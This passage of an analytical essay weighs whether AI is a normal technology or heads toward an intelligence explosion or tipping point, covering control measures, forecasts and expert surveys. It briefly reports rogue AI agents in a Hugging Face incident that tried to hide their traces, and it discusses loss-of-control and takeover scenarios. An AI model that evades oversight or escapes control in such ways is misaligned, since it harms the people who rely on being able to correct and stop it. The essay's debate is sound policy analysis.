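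Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Learning from real-world feedback is also slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar feedback loop because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan said in remarks published by O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would follow these same patterns.

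#### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They want to stop capability from turning into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, making it stop when it crosses a limit, and designing its actions so that people can reverse them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

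They also think that companies will want good control because badly controlled AI loses money. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. An AI that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

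#### Resilience

Because people disagree about the odds of disaster, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that help under most assumptions. It favors resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who find security flaws and protecting whistleblowers. The alternative is nonproliferation, which restricts who may have powerful AI. The paper argues that nonproliferation is brittle, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it, and dangerous, because it concentrates power in a few companies.

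#### How the view has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor made some concessions in 2026. Their essay on government intervention states that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can cause harm without first reorganising a company, and that governments have invested little in resilience so far. After the Hugging Face incident, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

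They still think the incident supports them on an important point. The public learned about rogue agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They argue that existing precautions would have prevented the attack, and that money spent on control is likely to do more good than the same money spent on alignment. But they now say that companies will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods, rather than just applying old ones.

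Slow diffusion is a good answer to someone who expects a sudden takeover next year, but a weaker one to the claim that change could be permanent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer continuity with past technologies from gradual impacts, and then infer from that continuity that AI is normal. The tipping-point equation supports the objection, because in it a gradual push still produces a jump. Slow diffusion gives people time to act, but they will use it only if they can see a reason to.

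Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from market forces has a similar gap. A crash shows everyone that a car was unsafe, but in gradual disempowerment the AI does what its owner asked, the owner makes money, and there is no obvious failure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets and regulators did badly with social media, where it was hard to prove what had caused the harm. They also admit that if a person has to approve every decision, either that person stops checking properly or a less careful rival wins. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure. The two sides disagree about whether lighter supervision, such as audits and alarms, would keep people in charge or only make them feel that they were.

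The 2025 essay leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That is reasonable for one essay, but it leaves the argument about armies and police that no longer need people unanswered. The essay also proposes publishing models' weights, which gives defenders better tools and spreads power more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments could then restrict later releases, but no one could take back the weights already published.

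### Whether the explosion matters

The economist and blogger Noah Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion deserves so much debate. When he introduced Naam's September essay on his blog, he wrote that AI would look godlike by 2040 with or without one. He developed the argument in November 2026.

Smith reasons that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, AI will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. His reason is much the same as Vinge's, who thought that banning such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Smith also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once an explosion starts. He adds that steady progress could be just as dangerous, since AI went from failing at simple addition to solving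 problems that no mathematician had been able to solve in about three years, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

Many of the dangers of AI do not require an intelligence explosion. Gradual disempowerment doesn't, and neither does the danger in Hawking's analogy of an anthill flooded by a hydroelectric project. This makes steady progress more worrying, but it doesn't make an explosion less worrying, because an explosion would leave less time to respond. A government can hold elections, run trials and repeal a bad law in five years, but not in five weeks.

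Smith's claim that a delay of a few years is "small potatoes" is harder to defend, because people could use the time. If AI progress slowed by half while work on safety and resilience continued at its old pace, people would do twice as much of that work for each step in AI's abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz puts a high value on even short delays in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written the same month but not as a reply to Smith. He thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027, and says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that soon. He reports that Paul Christiano, who predicted a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

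Mowshowitz and Christiano may be wrong about the dates, since both rely on judgement. Mowshowitz himself warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Whatever the dates, the value of a delay depends on whether there is useful work left to do, and almost everyone in this dispute, including Narayanan and Kapoor, has listed some.

Smith also treats the threshold as fixed by assuming that an explosion will happen if it is possible. Whether AI research feeds on itself depends partly on how many chips a company has and how much of the research it hands over to AI, and governments can influence both. Even if they can't prevent the threshold from being reached, they can influence which safeguards are in place and who controls the leading systems when it is.

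In July, Smith (2026) noted in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI was solving famous mathematical problems while most people still commuted to work, sat at a computer and collected a salary. Long-distance trucking even employed slightly more people than ten years earlier. This seems to favour the normal view, since a normal technology would look like this after a few years of use. But a society on its way to a tipping point would look the same, because x moves by less than half a unit before it jumps by more than one and a half.

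## Telling the two kinds of claim apart and judging the evidence

An ordinary technology and an approaching tipping point can look alike for years, so it helps to know what kind of change a claim about AI predicts before weighing the evidence for it. The table divides claims of a break with the past into two columns, because an intelligence explosion and a tipping point can each happen without the other.

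| | Automation claim | Intelligence explosion | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The level of output, and who earns it | The growth law of AI progress | The stable state in which society rests |
| Who does the improving | People, who build tools for other people | More and more, AI systems | Nobody has to, once society is past the threshold |
| Time people need and time they get | Both usually run to years or decades | People need years and may get months | There may be decades, but the warning may come late |
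| Can people go back? | Yes, at a cost | Speed alone doesn't decide this | No, or only by doing much more than removing the cause |
| Evidence that would count | Hiring, wages, prices, hours saved | Progress that keeps speeding up while staff and chips stay fixed | A known process that holds the new state in place |
| Remedy | Retraining and transfers, mostly afterwards | Safeguards and pacing, agreed in advance | Keeping the skills, votes and off-switches needed to return |

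The remedies differ mainly in timing. A government can retrain clerks after they lose their jobs, but it would have to agree on limits to the pace of AI research before an intelligence explosion began.

### Six dated statements

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), makes an automation claim. Experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gains came steadily across many tasks, the "rising tide" of the title, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

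Christiano predicted a slow takeoff in 2018. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argued, among other things, that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. He thought they wouldn't be doing this if the singularity had arrived.

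| Date | Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Vinge: machines taking over ever higher-level jobs are a symptom of the coming Singularity | Explosion, with automation as its warning sign |
| December 2014 | Hawking: AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede people | Explosion, with permanence assumed |
| 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | Automation, unusually fast |
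| July 2026 | Mertens and colleagues: AI will manage most text-based tasks by 2030 | Automation, fairly gradual |
| September 2026 | Christiano: irreversible loss of control may be near | Tipping point |
| Mid-2026 | Marcus: companies are rehiring, so there is no singularity | Slides from automation to explosion |

Rehiring is good evidence that AI couldn't yet do those jobs, which is a point about automation. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because a bank could rehire its call-centre staff in the same month that an AI company handed most of its experiments to machines. Marcus's better argument, elsewhere in the post, is that people can still shut these systems off if they want to. That bears directly on whether society has passed a point of no return.

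### Mixed cases

Suppose AI stops improving in 2030, when it is about as good as a competent office worker, and firms spend the next five years installing it. Most office workers could lose their jobs even if no AI had ever built a better AI. By the table, this is still an automation claim, and transfers are the right remedy. But governments would have to prepare the payments in advance, since few could build a system to support tens of millions of people during the crisis. The job losses could also become a tipping point if people who no longer worked lost the bargaining power to reverse them.

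The opposite case is an explosion in research that hardly affects jobs at first. If 10,000 researchers at AI companies lost their jobs to AI, they would make up fewer than one in ten thousand American workers, too few to show up in national employment figures. Disruption in the labour market might follow, and Chan and colleagues list it among the risks that an explosion would bring forward.

Employment is therefore a poor test of whether an explosion has begun. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that one is starting. The table uses invented numbers to show how far three observations should move that belief.

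| Observation | Chance of seeing it if an explosion is starting | Chance of seeing it if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment falls | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Employment holds steady | 40% | 50% | 8% |
| AI progress keeps speeding up with fixed staff and chips | 80% | 5% | 64% |

At first, changes in employment should barely affect the estimated probability of an intelligence explosion. Recessions, high interest rates and ordinary automation also destroy jobs, and employment could stay steady during the early stages of an explosion because they would take place in a few companies. But if AI that was better and cheaper than people at everything had been on sale for ten years and employment still hadn't changed, that would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the theory.

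### Forecasting records

Many people dismiss singularity arguments because earlier predicted dates have passed. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, and that the deadline keeps moving if people keep repeating "within thirty years". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) therefore gave a specific range, 2005 to 2030.

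That window is still open, but it will be hard to judge whether Vinge's forecast came true, because he counted combinations of people and computers as a possible route to superhuman intelligence. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Readers could therefore count his forecast as fulfilled in 1993 or as still unfulfilled in 2031, depending on how strictly they interpret it.

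Musk's dates are easier to check. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans within five years, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. He had earlier predicted 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) records that he moved the date to 2026 once 2025 had passed. Electrek is hostile to Musk, but its comparison with his promises about self-driving cars is fair. It reports that every year from 2019 to 2025 he promised Tesla would deliver them by the end of the year.

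More careful forecasters have also changed their minds a lot. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all programming in 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion. By January 2026 the group expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. (Kokotajlo said that its estimates had been later than 2027 even when the scenario came out.)

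The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the November update, whose title describes the explosion as likely to happen "in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complained that many such revisions after METR's report on Anthropic only corrected an earlier failure to take the companies' own figures seriously. Whatever the reason, estimates that move several years later and then back again in under two years shouldn't be the only basis for a policy.

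Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Nineteen years later, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

A recent example comes from people who were not especially sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports estimates of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, AI had already made most of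 the progress that the experts expected by December.

A missed date is stronger evidence against a forecaster's timing than against the mechanism behind the forecast. An engineer who wrongly predicts that a cracked bridge will fall by Christmas may still be right that the crack is dangerous. But after several missed dates, people have good reason to discount the engineer's next one and ask for a measurement of the crack.

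### What surveys of experts found

Surveys don't rely on one person's record, but the answers depend heavily on the questions. AI Impacts polled AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in April and May 2026.

| Who answered | What they had to date | Median answer |
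|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, as the institute defines it | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |

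The institute counts a system as AGI if it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human. Participants forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

The headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065, so their overall probability passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

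The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although it is hard to see which occupation would be safe from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. In the previous round, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group put the two questions to different people, and the gap was even wider. AI Impacts doesn't know why the wording matters so much, and until somebody finds out, neither date deserves much trust.

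The trend may be more informative. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, the median answer was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, the median was 18 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an old pattern in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the evidence for it is limited. The latest median fits that pattern, although the 2016 one did not. The next few surveys will show whether the date keeps getting closer or stays 18 years away.

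AI Impacts got replies from only about 10% of the researchers it contacted. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because it recruited people who had published papers and those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they came out.

None of these dates is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could produce AGI without an explosion, and an explosion could begin before AGI, with AI that was good at little besides research. A pilot study in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to forecasting one. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. That would be only a threefold speed-up, well short of making years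 of progress in months.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. Electricity, the standard comparison in claims about automation, was the single level they thought most likely, but they gave the two higher levels together the same chance.

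### Authority and interest

Hawking's fame did much to spread the argument. As a physicist, he could speak with authority about what the laws of physics allow, but he had no special evidence about how AI research would go.

80,000 Hours' review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, says the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of models, but they don't define AGI clearly, which makes their forecasts hard to check. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted his prediction with the much later dates most experts give.

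The people best placed to judge AI progress also have the most money at stake. Musk made his April 2024 forecast while trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI, and Electrek argues that Tesla's share price depends on investors seeing the company as an AI business. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Saying that AI is about to transform everything helps sell such shares, even when the speaker presents it as a warning.

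Interviews suggest that researchers' views on explosive growth vary with where they work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may have seen better models than the academics had. Or people who believe in an explosion may be more likely to join those companies, and owning shares may give them more reason to keep believing in it. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

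Some insiders address the suspicion themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that colleagues sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In a series of video interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

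Coxon's resignation shows that he was sincere and makes it less likely that he was advertising for his employer, but it doesn't show that he was right. Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or when outsiders can check it. By both standards, Pachocki's signature under the statement that automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion is more useful than Altman's announcement that we were in the singularity. Sceptics can have interests too, since a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think the danger is remote.

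### High stakes and small probabilities

Many people who doubt that an explosion is coming still want safeguards, because they multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. On average it would save eight million lives, at $12,500 each. American regulators accept safety rules that cost more than $10 million for each life saved. By that standard, lowering the chance by one in 800,000 would justify the programme.

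This ease worries critics. Suppose somebody claims that your donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a future civilisation of a hundred billion billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected hundred million lives saved, so you should apparently give him the money before giving any to a hospital. If you doubt the probability, he can add more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most agree that something is wrong with the argument, but they disagree about what.

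The objection is strong against anyone whose argument depends on such numbers, but weaker against people who think the probability is large. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier.

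But little evidence supports these numbers. Hinton said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The AI Impacts question combines extinction with outcomes that people would survive, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the previous survey may have been biased towards alarm. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

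IDM also reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. However, losses of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in the study, and a single very bad hurricane can cost that much.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how much a particular safeguard would lower the risk, which surveys don't provide. A 10% risk doesn't justify a programme that wouldn't reduce it. A badly designed safeguard could even raise the risk, for instance by giving one government or company control of the best AI.

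Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About sixty million people die each year. If a one-year pause postponed cures that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die, and the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 13,000 to offset those deaths. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may find that easy to believe, while someone who thinks it is one in a million can reject the pause without objecting on philosophical grounds to reasoning from small probabilities. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about the probabilities and which safeguards work.

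### The distraction charge

Etzioni complained in 2017 that talk of superhuman AI distracts people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and the complaint is still common. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. The complaint is about priorities, so it could be true even if an intelligence explosion were likely.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about it but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

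Experts also seem able to worry about both. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 30% considered it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet most respondents saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society. In the study of 272 experts, five risks stayed above 10% after the panel allowed for cost-effective precautions. They included weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment.

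These results don't rule out distraction where it would matter most, among politicians and research funders. The charge is mainly about how they spend their time and money, but the experiments measured what members of the public worried about after reading headlines. To test the charge, somebody would have to count hearings, laws and grants before and after a wave of warnings. Whether addressing one kind of harm conflicts with addressing the other also depends on the policy. A pause on training the largest models would do little about biased hiring software already on sale, whereas independent audits of AI companies could cover both kinds of harm.
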